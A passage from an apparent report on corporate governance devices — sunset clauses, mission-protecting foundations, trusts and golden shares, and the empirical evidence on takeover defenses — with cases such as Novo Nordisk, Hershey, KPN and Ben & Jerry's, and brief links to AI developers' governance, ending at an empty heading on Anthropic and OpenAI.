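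| Ownership level | Her stake falls below a set percentage | By not selling below that level | The controller, for as long as she can afford to hold |

A sunset clause with a fixed date is the hardest kind to avoid, but only if the founder cannot decide the vote on it alone. If high-vote shares count in full when shareholders vote on an extension, a founder with a majority of the votes can extend her own control. She may also be able to delete the clause before the date arrives, since her votes can carry a charter amendment if the board proposes it. Drafters can prevent both by requiring the separate consent of low-vote shareholders.

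Ownership sunsets address the incentive problem most directly because they tie votes to a minimum stake, but the level of that stake matters a good deal. A founder with ten votes per share loses her majority when her stake falls to 9.1 percent, even without a sunset. A sunset at 5 percent therefore takes effect only after she has lost her majority, and just above that level she still has more than a third of the votes.

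Event sunsets suit a structure meant to protect particular people. Anthropic's Class F share, for instance, lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the entity that holds it, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such a clause covers founders who die or leave, but not those who stay and change their minds.

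About two-thirds of the dual-class companies in Kim and Michaely's 2019 data had a sunset clause, but most of these clauses depended on share transfers or ownership levels that the controller could manage. Kim and Michaely called most of them ineffective and favoured age limits or a recurring vote by low-vote shareholders. The 2026 paper draws on the same data project but is much less favourable to sunsets.

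### What exchanges and investors allow

Under a common policy since 1994, American exchanges have let companies list with several classes of shares but barred them, once listed, from reducing the voting rights of existing shareholders. Adams and Ferreira describe evidence from 1930s Belgium that gives some support for treating companies more strictly if they adopt dual-class shares late. When the Brussels exchange marked dual-class companies with asterisks, share prices fell sharply at those that had adopted the structure late, mostly after listing. Those prices rose when parliament abolished unequal votes in 1934. Share prices at companies that had been dual-class since their founding did not react to the asterisks and reacted slightly negatively to abolition.

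American policy lets each company decide whether to adopt a sunset. In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require sunsets of at most seven years for newly listed dual-class companies. A committee of the House of Representatives considered a similar bill in 2021. Other markets have become more permissive of dual-class shares. Hong Kong and Singapore opened their exchanges to dual-class listings in 2018, London did the same for its top tier in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive on multiple-vote shares in 2024.

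Investors continue to object to dual-class shares after companies list. Between 2021 and 2023, shareholders submitted proposals to end dual-class structures at nearly three times the annual average of the previous decade, according to Kim and colleagues. Mutual funds are also less likely to support the directors of newly listed dual-class companies. A controller with a majority of the votes can ignore both forms of opposition. Investors have more influence before a listing, when they can still refuse to buy, but founders with plenty of private funding can wait. Aggarwal and colleagues, whose work Adams and Ferreira review, found that founder-controlled companies were much less likely than other dual-class companies to accept sunset clauses based on dates or ownership.

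## Trusts, foundations and golden shares that lock in a mission

A founder with high-vote shares can protect a company's purpose only while she holds the shares and still believes in the purpose. To protect it for longer, she can give the votes to a guardian, a body that controls the company or can veto certain changes. A legal document binds the guardian to a stated purpose, such as paying for research or keeping a newspaper independent. The guardian's members have little or no claim on the profits, so they are less tempted by a high bid. But they also lose little if the company does badly, and often no shareholder can replace them.

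### Foundations that control companies

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the shares in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but about 77 percent of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times the votes of the listed ones. The foundation's charter forbids it to sell those high-vote shares. The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up in 1876 to support science, controls the beer company Carlsberg with about 30 percent of its capital.

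The Novo foundation's board chooses most of its own successors, and employees elect the rest. At Carlsberg, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters picks the foundation's directors from among its members. Carlsberg's arrangement makes it harder for a small group to keep reappointing itself, though the academy's members may know little about running a brewing company.

Nobody owns a Danish foundation, so a government agency supervises it. The agency can remove unfit board members, and a foundation needs the state's consent to change its charter. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to keep a majority of the Carlsberg company's capital. In 2007 the foundation obtained a change that let it hold as little as a quarter, provided it kept a majority of the votes. The company could then issue new shares to help pay for a large acquisition. The foundation's purpose stayed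 the same, but it now bore a smaller part of any loss from its decisions.

Guardians can also act quickly against managers. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price collapsed, the foundation wanted to replace more of the company's board than the board had proposed. The chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, also became the company's chair. The foundation needed no bidder or proxy fight, but having one person lead both bodies weakens the foundation as a check on the company.

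### How foundation-owned companies perform

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the economist Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors, found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Thomsen's research group estimates that a foundation-owned company has about a 60 percent chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent for other companies.

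Much of that gap could come from selection. Founders rarely set up a foundation to hold a failing business, so a company has usually survived its riskiest years before the foundation takes over. Suppose 30 percent of all companies reach age 20 and a third of those reach 40, so that 10 percent of all companies survive 40 years. If foundations took over a random sample of 20-year-old companies and had no effect on them, 33 percent of that sample would reach 40. Foundations also tend to choose stronger companies, which would widen the gap further. In a study that counts takeovers as deaths, a foundation's refusal to sell also counts as better survival, even if a buyer would have run the company well.

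Financial performance is a better test of whether guardians let managers become lazy. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did no worse than other listed companies. This is some evidence against the theory that companies need owners with money at stake, but the same selection problem applies, since a good company may do well despite weak supervision.

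The low turnover of managers could mean that foundations are patient with good managers or that they tolerate bad ones. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", meaning how far a foundation's structure separates its board from the company's management and makes board members look at the business as outside owners would. Companies performed better where the distance was greater. Because foundations owned all the companies, the comparison avoids the question of which founders choose foundations, but it doesn't rule out that well-run groups also set up better structures.

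The results come from a country where the state supervises foundations closely. American tax law generally stops a private foundation from holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, so American founders have had to use other designs.

### Purpose trusts and golden shares

In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave away the business, which was worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which were 2 percent of the total. It elects the company's board but has almost no claim on the profits. The other 98 percent of shares, which carry no votes, went to a nonprofit that spends the profits on environmental causes. Family members and close advisers oversee the trust, so in its first generation it depends heavily on the people who created it.

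Unlike an ordinary trust, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for breaking its terms, so American state laws let the trust deed name someone to enforce them. A court can appoint an enforcer if the deed does not. Many states limit purpose trusts to a fixed number of years, but some, including Delaware, let them last forever.

The Scott Trust has owned Britain's *Guardian* newspaper since 1936 and exists to secure its financial and editorial independence. In 2008 its trustees moved its assets into a company, the Scott Trust Limited, partly because a trust of that kind could not last indefinitely. The company's board chooses its own members. In December 2024 the board agreed to sell the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s sister paper, to a younger media company, despite a strike by journalists at both papers, who had no vote on the sale. The trust took a 9 percent stake in the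 buyer. The trust's purpose gave the *Guardian* priority, and the board argued that the *Observer* would get more investment.

A golden share lets its holder veto or outvote the other shareholders on a few listed matters, usually a sale or a change of purpose, but not run the company. When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a golden share to a separate company whose directors were to protect the agency's independence. The rules barred any single shareholder from holding 15 percent or more. In 2008 those directors let the Thomson family's holding company take about 53 percent of the merged Thomson Reuters, after it had promised to support the principles of independence. As with a poison pill, the protection depended on the judgement of the people who could waive it.

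| Design | Who chooses and removes the guardians | Who can enforce the purpose | How the purpose can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundation | Its own board, employees or an outside academy; a state agency can remove unfit members | Mainly the state agency | The board proposes and the state must consent |
| American purpose trust | Whoever the deed names | An enforcer named in the deed or appointed by a court | As the deed or a court allows |
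| Scott Trust Limited | Its own board | Its members, under company law | Its members vote, within limits set in its articles |
| Golden share | The body that holds the share | The holder, by using its veto | Only with the holder's consent |
| Dutch protective foundation | Usually its own board; a court can remove members | People with a legal interest, through the courts | The board if the deed allows it, otherwise a court |

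### KPN and the foundation in reserve

Many listed Dutch companies have a protective foundation that normally owns no shares but holds an option to buy a large block of new voting shares if someone threatens to take control. KPN, the former state telephone company, had given such an option to an independent foundation. On August 9, 2013, América Móvil, the Mexican telecoms group controlled by Carlos Slim, said it would offer €2.40 a share for the roughly 70 percent of KPN it did not own. The foundation used its option on August 29.

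The foundation received about 4.26 billion KPN preference shares, almost as many as there were ordinary shares, which gave it just under half of all votes. América Móvil's share of the votes fell from 29.8 percent to about 14.9 percent. The foundation paid a quarter of the shares' face value of €0.24, or about €255 million in total. The price América Móvil offered valued KPN at about €10 billion, so the foundation acquired nearly half the votes for about 2.5 percent of the company's value. América Móvil withdrew its offer in October, and KPN's shareholders approved cancelling the new shares in January 2014.

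Unlike an American poison pill, this defense cuts a bidder's votes while leaving most of the value of the bidder's shares intact, and a separate body decides when to use it. Dutch courts expect such a defense to be proportionate and temporary. Takeover rules also put pressure on a foundation to give up its votes within two years, after which it loses its exemption from having to bid for the whole company. The foundation's independence from management is limited, however, because KPN granted the option and the foundation's purpose was to protect KPN's interests. It was therefore always more likely to side with the board than with a bidder.

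### Hershey and the attorney general

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust that funds a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust held about 77 percent of the votes and 31 percent of the equity, and more than half of its wealth was in Hershey shares. In July of that year, news broke that the trustees wanted to sell the company, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The chewing gum company Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion.

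The children could hardly sue the trustees. In most American states the attorney general enforces charitable trusts on the public's behalf, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale because it would harm the town of Hershey. The court temporarily blocked the sale in September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon it, and the shares fell back to $65.

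Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including some $850 million for the trust itself. They argued that the school would have been better off with more diversified investments. Fisher was running for governor at the time, and the people who feared for their jobs could vote, unlike most of the children. However, Hershey had built the town, the company and the school together, and he may well have wanted the trust to keep all three. Pennsylvania's legislature sided with Fisher later in 2002 by requiring trustees in this position to consider the effect on the community before giving up control.

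In 2016, after years of complaints about the trustees' pay and conduct, the attorney general's office also got the trust's board to agree to limit members to ten years of service. A public enforcer can therefore remove guardians who have stayed too long, but it may also interpret a trust's purpose to suit its own politics.

### The agreement at Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its mission while selling all of its shares. In April 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever agreed to buy it for $43.60 a share. Neither founder, Ben Cohen or Jerry Greenfield, favoured the outcome, but shareholders were pressing for a sale (The Seattle Times, *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out*, 2000). Cohen had earlier led a group that proposed to take the company private at $38 a share (van den Hoek, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, 2025).

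The founders' side obtained an unusual merger agreement, which Cohen (2022), in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, later put before a court. It gave Ben & Jerry's a board of eleven:

- the chief executive, whom Unilever appoints after consulting a committee of the board;
- seven independent directors, who choose the candidates for their own seats each year;
- two directors chosen by Meadowbrook Lane, an outside company;
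- one director chosen by Unilever.

Unilever had to elect whomever each group chose. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block new products, marketing or uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not give the board. It also made the final decision on the annual business plan.

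The agreement was much weaker on enforcement. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. In the merger agreement, that right covers matters such as staff benefits, the living wage policy and a fund for socially minded suppliers. Individual directors can also sue over the appointment and removal of directors. Directors have no such right under the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the agreement and could sue under those clauses, but Unilever would own Ben & Jerry's.

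The agreement has a general amendment clause, although Van den Hoek writes that it had no provision for modifying this structure. The clause requires the signatures of all the parties and of anyone with a right to enforce the provision being amended. For Ben & Jerry's, consent had to come from a majority of the directors who were already in office in 2000 and had stayed on, or from someone they authorised. That protected the agreement from Unilever's nominees, but left the power to amend with a group that could only shrink. The agreement has no rule for who should consent once those directors have all gone.

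### The dispute over Israel

The arrangement worked for two decades. In 2008, a chief executive appointed by Unilever proposed closing a factory in Vermont. The board found this inconsistent with the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan.

In 2019 Ben & Jerry's board began to look into sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2021 the company announced that it would stop selling there and would not renew its Israeli distributor's licence. Unilever at first acknowledged the board's right to decide on the social mission. Pension funds in several American states, some of which had laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, then began to sell their Unilever shares. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the distributor, which could keep selling the ice cream in the West Bank.

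Both sides could cite the agreement, because the sale was a financial transaction that also determined who could use the brand. The board voted 5 to 2 to sue. In August a federal judge refused to block the sale during the case because he found the threatened harm too speculative, and the parties then settled. The board's power over the trademark failed in this first serious test. Unilever could complete a sale in a day, but the board needed a court to undo it. The sale also left the distributor with permanent rights, so the board ended up further from its goal than before it acted. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter treat this outcome as a warning for AI developers with similar guardians.

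In the settlement, Unilever promised again to respect the board's responsibility for the mission. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements on the war in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. In March 2025 Ben & Jerry's also alleged that Unilever had removed the ice cream maker's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism, and had done so without the required consultation. Unilever denied any censorship and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

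### New owner, new rules for directors

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9 percent stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Unilever's merger agreement with Ben & Jerry's bound successors, so it remained in force after the spin-off. But the new owner was preparing to list on the stock market and did not want a public quarrel with its best-known brand.

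In October 2025 Magnum's chief lawyer told Ben & Jerry's independent directors that their chair, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer eligible to serve. Their reply, dated December 3, appears in their *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). They unanimously refused to ask for her removal, which under the agreement should have ended the matter.

Magnum introduced new eligibility rules instead. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that a retroactive nine-year term limit forced out three directors, including Mittal. Six of the eight board members had left by late January 2026, and the two remaining had links to Magnum and Unilever. The agreement required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct, which gave Magnum some basis for setting standards of behaviour, but it didn't limit how many one-year terms a director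 could serve.

Van den Hoek concluded in 2025 that the independent board's composition was "surprisingly resilient" and a better protection than the promises about the mission. Within a year, the new rules had removed most of the board. The agreement restricted removal but did not adequately specify who could declare a director ineligible. Charters whose supermajority clauses covered amendments but not mergers had the same gap.

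On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports his finding that the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over $4.5 million in missed payments under the 2022 settlement also continue. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

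Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. If the court upholds the eligibility rules, the owner will have removed most of the guardians without using its restricted power to dismiss them.

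The foundation's funding was vulnerable from the start. The agreement guaranteed annual contributions for ten years, after which they would continue unless the foundation's activities and performance ceased to be "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". In July 2026 the foundation said its work was at risk unless Magnum restored its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December 1 the foundation was planning to close by the end of the year (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Magnum calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization". The brand's sales grew more than 9 percent in the third quarter, so the dispute does not seem to have driven many customers away.

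### Who should judge a guardian?

The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had no shareholder votes. They had a promise about how the sole shareholder would vote, and had to go to court whenever it broke that promise. A Danish foundation or the Patagonia trust holds the voting shares itself, so the company cannot escape its control without its consent. Controlling the votes would probably have protected the Ben & Jerry's directors better than more detailed wording about the mission.

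It would also have made them harder to remove if they behaved badly. In counterclaims filed on September 4, 2026, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board, and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The independent directors had already rejected an earlier set of allegations as fabricated or distorted.

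No court has decided which account is accurate. If Magnum's is, the only people who could ask for Mittal's removal included friends she had appointed, whereas her account implies that the owner invented an eligibility rule to get rid of a critic. The agreement left the judgement to her colleagues, but Magnum in effect made it instead, and neither was neutral. Hershey's trustees also accepted term limits, but they agreed them with a public official who could not take their seats or profit from the company.

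## Do takeover defenses entrench incumbents? Evidence across devices

Most American companies have several takeover defenses. According to Karpoff and Wittry's survey *Corporate Takeover Defenses* (2023), about 97 percent of large listed companies and 92 percent of newly listed ones have at least one of six common defenses. Because the effects of individual defenses are hard to separate, some researchers have counted how many each company has. Others have studied state laws that gave many companies new protection at the same time.

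### Counting defenses

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, scored about 1,500 large American companies on 24 rules that affect the balance of power between shareholders and managers. A company received one point for each rule that weakened shareholders' power, even if the rule might also make them richer. Gompers and his co-authors called companies with at most five points "democracies" and those with 14 or more "dictatorships".

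In the 1990s, an investor who bought shares in the democracies and bet against the dictatorships would have earned 8.5 percent a year more than standard models of risk predicted. The gap in value also widened. Each extra point was associated with a Tobin's *q* 0.022 lower in 1990 and 0.114 lower in 1999.

Some of the 24 rules have little to do with keeping control, such as those that cover directors' legal costs. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, narrowed the list to six:

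- staggered boards;
- poison pills;
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws;
- supermajority requirements for mergers;
- supermajority requirements for charter amendments;
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

Their "entrenchment index" gives a company one point for each of the six provisions it has. The table shows how far the logarithm of industry-adjusted *q* was below its level at companies with none of the six. A figure of −0.10 means that industry-adjusted *q* was roughly 10 percent lower. The last column comes from following the same companies over time.

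| Defenses out of six | Comparing different companies | Following the same companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.092 | −0.056 |
| 2 | −0.146 | −0.065 |
| 3 | −0.155 | −0.077 |
| 4 | −0.206 | −0.104 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.282 | −0.107 |

The other 18 rules showed no link with lower value. Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015) indicates how widely researchers adopted the shorter list. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) criticizes such studies for encouraging people to equate good governance with strong shareholder rights.

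Bebchuk and his co-authors chose the six rules by picking those that institutional investors had opposed in shareholder votes, using voting records from the end of the period they studied. This is a weakness, since investors may have turned against certain rules because the companies that had them were already doing badly. The index would then partly reflect the result it was supposed to test.

### Do weak companies adopt more defenses?

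As with staggered boards, low value may lead companies to adopt defenses, rather than defenses lowering value. Even if defenses had no effect on value, if 80 of 100 companies with a *q* of 1 adopted them and only 40 of 100 companies with a *q* of 2 did, the average *q* would be 1.33 among companies with defenses and 1.75 among those without.

Gompers and colleagues made no strong claim about cause. They looked for signs that managers in the 1980s had foreseen trouble and protected themselves in advance, but found none. However, other differences between the companies explained up to a third of the gap in performance. For instance, comparing each company with its own industry cut the monthly gap in returns from 0.71 to 0.47 percentage points.

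Bebchuk and colleagues found that companies with more defenses in 1990 had lower values around the end of the decade, even after adjusting for their value in 1990. The gaps are about half as large in the last column of the table, which also removes permanent differences between companies. Even that comparison can mislead, because a board may add a defense after the company's value has fallen, which is the order Catan found for poison pills.

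Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found the link with share returns from 1991 to 1999 but not from 2000 to 2008. They argue that investors had learned to tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones, so share prices already reflected the difference. This is plausible, since attention to governance had grown. The same reasoning applies to dual-class shares that sell at a discount and then earn normal returns. Another possibility is that the 1990s were an unusual decade for the stock market.

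### State laws and the quiet life

State laws seemed to offer a way around the problem, because most companies do not choose when their state protects them. The most studied type is the business combination law. Under Delaware's version, passed in 1988, anyone who acquires a company without its board's prior approval must wait three years before merging with it or selling its assets. Many buyers expect to make their money through these transactions.

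Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used state antitakeover laws in a 2003 study of individual factories. According to *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2025), they found that companies that gained protection paid their workers more and closed fewer old plants, but their productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that protected managers prefer a "quiet life", avoiding painful decisions and keeping their workers content.

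Competition might prevent this, because a badly run company loses customers whether or not anyone can buy it. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found in 2010 that protection was associated with worse performance in industries with little competition. This strengthens the case that managerial slack explains the worse performance, since there is no obvious reason a coincidence in timing would affect only the less competitive industries. Competition is less reassuring for a safety rule, because a developer that loosens its safety specification may gain customers from its rivals.

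Karpoff and Wittry (2018) showed in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* that the state-law studies rely on a simple reading of legal history that is wrong in several ways. Many companies that researchers had treated as newly protected already had their own defenses or the protection of other state laws. Courts did not settle the validity of business combination laws until 1989, so a law may not have protected companies as soon as the state passed it. Some companies had also lobbied for the laws, so their protection was partly their own choice.

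Karpoff and Wittry re-estimated the effect of business combination laws on seven measures, including profits, investment and debt. A simple model linked the laws to changes in all seven, but after adjusting for legal history, they could detect an effect on only three. The estimated fall in return on assets, a measure of profit, shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 0.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Baker replies that the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the adjustment changed anything.

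Researchers may also have concentrated on the wrong laws. In 2017, Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined five decades of hostile takeovers and found that fair price laws had reduced them. These laws typically require a bidder with a large stake to pay the remaining shareholders at least as much as it paid earlier sellers, unless the board or a supermajority of shareholders agrees to less. This eases the pressure to sell that Lipton described, so some of the bids the laws prevented may have relied on that pressure.

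Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan went further in 2016. Since a board can adopt a poison pill overnight, they argued, state laws add no real protection, and any link between the laws and company behaviour must be a coincidence. When they corrected three influential studies, the results disappeared. Karpoff and Wittry answer that directors who adopt pills suffer for it in their later careers. Baker doubts that this shows the state laws add protection, because he sees no reason why investors would punish directors less for refusing a bid under a state law than for refusing it with a pill.

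Baker also found a flaw in the usual statistical method. States passed these laws in different years, so the method compares companies in late-adopting states partly with companies that were already protected. Suppose a law reduces profits by one percentage point each year it is in force, and one state passes it in 1986 and another in 1990. Between 1989 and 1991, profits fall by two points in the early state and by one point in the late state. The law would then appear to have raised profits by one point, although it lowered them in both states.

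With methods that avoid this error, Baker found little consistent effect on any of the seven measures. But his estimates are imprecise. For laws that authorise poison pills, the range for the effect on return on assets runs from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 2.8. That range includes the 1.1-point fall that Karpoff and Wittry estimated, so his results discredit the evidence for an effect but don't show that there was none. The November 2025 version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, reaches the same conclusion under a milder title.

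Laws that authorise pills may still be the most useful to study. *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value* (2026) uses these laws because they make a board's right to adopt a pill more certain, whether or not the board has adopted one. Catan's study of pills could not measure the value of that right.

Some evidence of slack does not depend on state laws. Karpoff and Wittry describe a 2016 study by Matthew Souther of closed-end funds, which are listed companies that own portfolios of investments. Funds with more takeover defenses had lower values, higher expenses and better-paid directors. Since the investments have their own market prices, outsiders can measure how far the value of a fund's shares falls below that of its portfolio. The same shortfall is harder to measure at an industrial company because its true worth is unknown.

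### Votes that could have gone either way

Close shareholder votes also provide evidence about cause and effect. If a proposal to drop a defense passes with 50.5 percent of the vote at one company and fails with 49.5 percent at another, the two companies are probably much alike. A difference that appears afterward is then likely to come from the outcome of the vote.

In *The Vote Is Cast*, Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012) applied this method to governance proposals at S&P 1500 companies. On the day of the vote, share prices rose 1.3 percent more when a proposal narrowly passed than when one narrowly failed. From this they estimated that each change in governance was worth 2.8 percent of a company's value. The second figure is higher because such votes are usually advisory, so passing a proposal only makes it more likely that the board will act.

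In a 2020 study of the same kind, the three found that votes to remove a defense made a takeover more likely and raised the price that bidders paid. They suggest that companies with fewer defenses attract more bidders. This finding counts against the argument that defenses help boards bargain for a higher price.

These studies are the best evidence that defenses can reduce value, but they cover only companies where about half of the votes already favoured a change, which excludes a young company with contented shareholders. Some boards that lost a vote on one defense responded by adding another, which makes the long-term effect harder to interpret. The method also assumes that neither side can steer a close result. But management can campaign harder when it expects a close vote, and at PSA it also controlled access to the ballots.

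### Which defenses keep bidders away?

Early studies found no link between a company's index score and its chance of being taken over. But companies that expect a bid have the most reason to adopt defenses, which can hide a deterrent effect. Karpoff and Wittry report that Karpoff, Robert Schonlau and Eric Wehrly adjusted for this bias in 2017 and found that companies with higher scores were less likely to be taken over.

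The same three researchers then examined each rule separately in 2022. At most 11 of the 24 rules in the Gompers index deterred takeovers, and only two of the six in the entrenchment index did. Four rules held up in the strictest tests:

- supermajority requirements for mergers;
- fair price rules;
- unequal voting rights;
- rules that let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders.

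Golden parachutes had the opposite effect, which makes sense because they pay executives to accept a takeover. The entrenchment index still counts them as protection.

Even effective defenses rarely make a company impossible to buy. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill against Elon Musk's bid in April 2022 and agreed to sell him the company ten days later.

### Errors in the indices

Much of this research depends on a few unreliable commercial datasets. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) collected three decades of charters from thousands of companies and found an error rate of more than 80 percent in the Gompers index. The index adds up 24 entries. If each entry were correct 93 percent of the time and the errors were independent, about 82 percent of companies would have at least one mistake in their score.

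Random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker, but here the corrections substantially weakened the link between governance and returns, which suggests the errors had helped produce it.

The data are especially poor for rules on amending a company's charter and bylaws, which are the closest parallel to rules on amending a safety specification. In the standard dataset, the share of large companies that limited charter amendments jumped from 3 percent in 2006 to 86.7 percent in 2007, almost certainly because the data provider had changed how it counted them. For 2016, the dataset lists 89.5 percent of companies as limiting shareholders' power to amend the bylaws, while the corrected figure is 38.8 percent. Gompers and colleagues also recorded every supermajority rule as present, whether it required 51 percent of the votes or all of them, so their index can't be used to determine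 how high a threshold should be.

### Defenses as a promise to business partners

In 2015, William Johnson, Jonathan Karpoff and Sangho Yi proposed the bonding hypothesis, which holds that takeover defenses help a young company make credible promises. This would give investors a reason to buy shares in new companies that have defenses, which they should refuse to do if defenses only protected bad managers.

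Suppose a manufacturer could save $15 million by redesigning its product around a young company's component. The redesign costs $10 million and is useless with any other supplier. The young company's managers promise to keep the price low, but a new owner could raise it and take $12 million of the savings. If the manufacturer sees a 50 percent chance of a takeover, it expects to lose $1 million on the redesign and declines. If defenses make the managers harder to replace and reduce that chance to 10 percent, the manufacturer expects to gain $3.8 million and becomes a customer.

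The pattern of adoption fits this account. Johnson and his co-authors found that newly listed companies were more likely to have defenses if they depended on large customers or strategic partners, and that among those companies, the ones with defenses tended to have higher valuations. Other researchers have found the same at mature companies with important business relationships. Lenders also seem to value the protection, since several studies link defenses to cheaper loans and lower bond yields. All of these companies chose their own defenses, so the evidence of causation is no stronger than it is for the indices.

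Bonding protects a promise against an acquirer, but not against the managers who made it. The manufacturer in the example has to trust the managers not to raise the price themselves once the redesign is finished. They have some reason to keep their word, because they will need other customers. Without such a reason, their protection from removal would make breaking the promise safer for them.

### Benefits that fade and defenses that stay

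Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2022), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, followed companies for up to 15 years after they listed. Defenses were associated with higher value at young companies and lower value at older ones. Karpoff and Wittry put the shift from higher to lower value at four or five years after listing, in a sample of 2,283 companies that went public between 1997 and 2011.

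The explanation is that a defense's benefits shrink and its costs grow as a company matures. An established company depends less on any one customer, and its managers usually own less of it than the founders did, which weakens their incentives. But companies rarely remove a defense. They made no change in 94 percent of the years studied, added defenses in 4.7 percent and removed them in only 1.3 percent. At that rate, fewer than one company in five would remove a defense in 15 years. Removal was more likely when a hedge fund owned shares or Harvard's Shareholder Rights Project had targeted the company, so it often took organised pressure from outside.

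This account could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Bebchuk and his co-authors studied mostly established companies and found that defenses were associated with lower firm value, while the 2015 bonding study looked at new companies and found that they were associated with higher value. Dual-class shares follow a similar pattern over time, although their advantage seems to last somewhat longer.

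Takeovers may produce part of the pattern. Cheap companies without defenses are easier to buy, so they drop out of the data, while those with defenses stay in. Older companies with defenses would then look worse on average even if they were run just as well as others. Many companies in the sample also listed during the technology boom around 2000, when prices were high and then collapsed.

### How much the evidence supports

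| Question | Best-supported answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do defenses deter takeovers? | Some do, but few rule one out | Fairly strong for defenses as a group, weak for ranking them |
| Do protected managers become slack? | Sometimes, especially where competition is weak | Moderate, and weaker since the criticism of the state-law studies |
| Do defenses lower a company's value? | Yes at companies whose shareholders are evenly split over them; the average for all companies is unknown | Moderate for the split companies, weak for the average |
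| Does the effect change with age? | Defenses probably help more in a company's early years than later | Moderate, with no natural experiment behind it |

Nearly all of these studies judge defenses by their effect on shareholders, which affects their conclusions. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected managers paid higher wages and kept old plants open. Workers might consider that good management, even though shareholders would consider it slack. Similarly, an AI developer's managers might use their protection to keep a safety team that investors would rather cut, or to raise their own pay. Profits and share prices would fall in both cases, so nobody could tell from an index study which had happened.

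Researchers have used state antitakeover laws to study corporate social responsibility as well as profits, but a company can become more socially responsible without keeping to its original purpose. To test whether defenses protect a mission, researchers would need to record what each company promised when it adopted its defenses and check years later whether it had kept that promise.

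## How Anthropic and OpenAI have used these defenses

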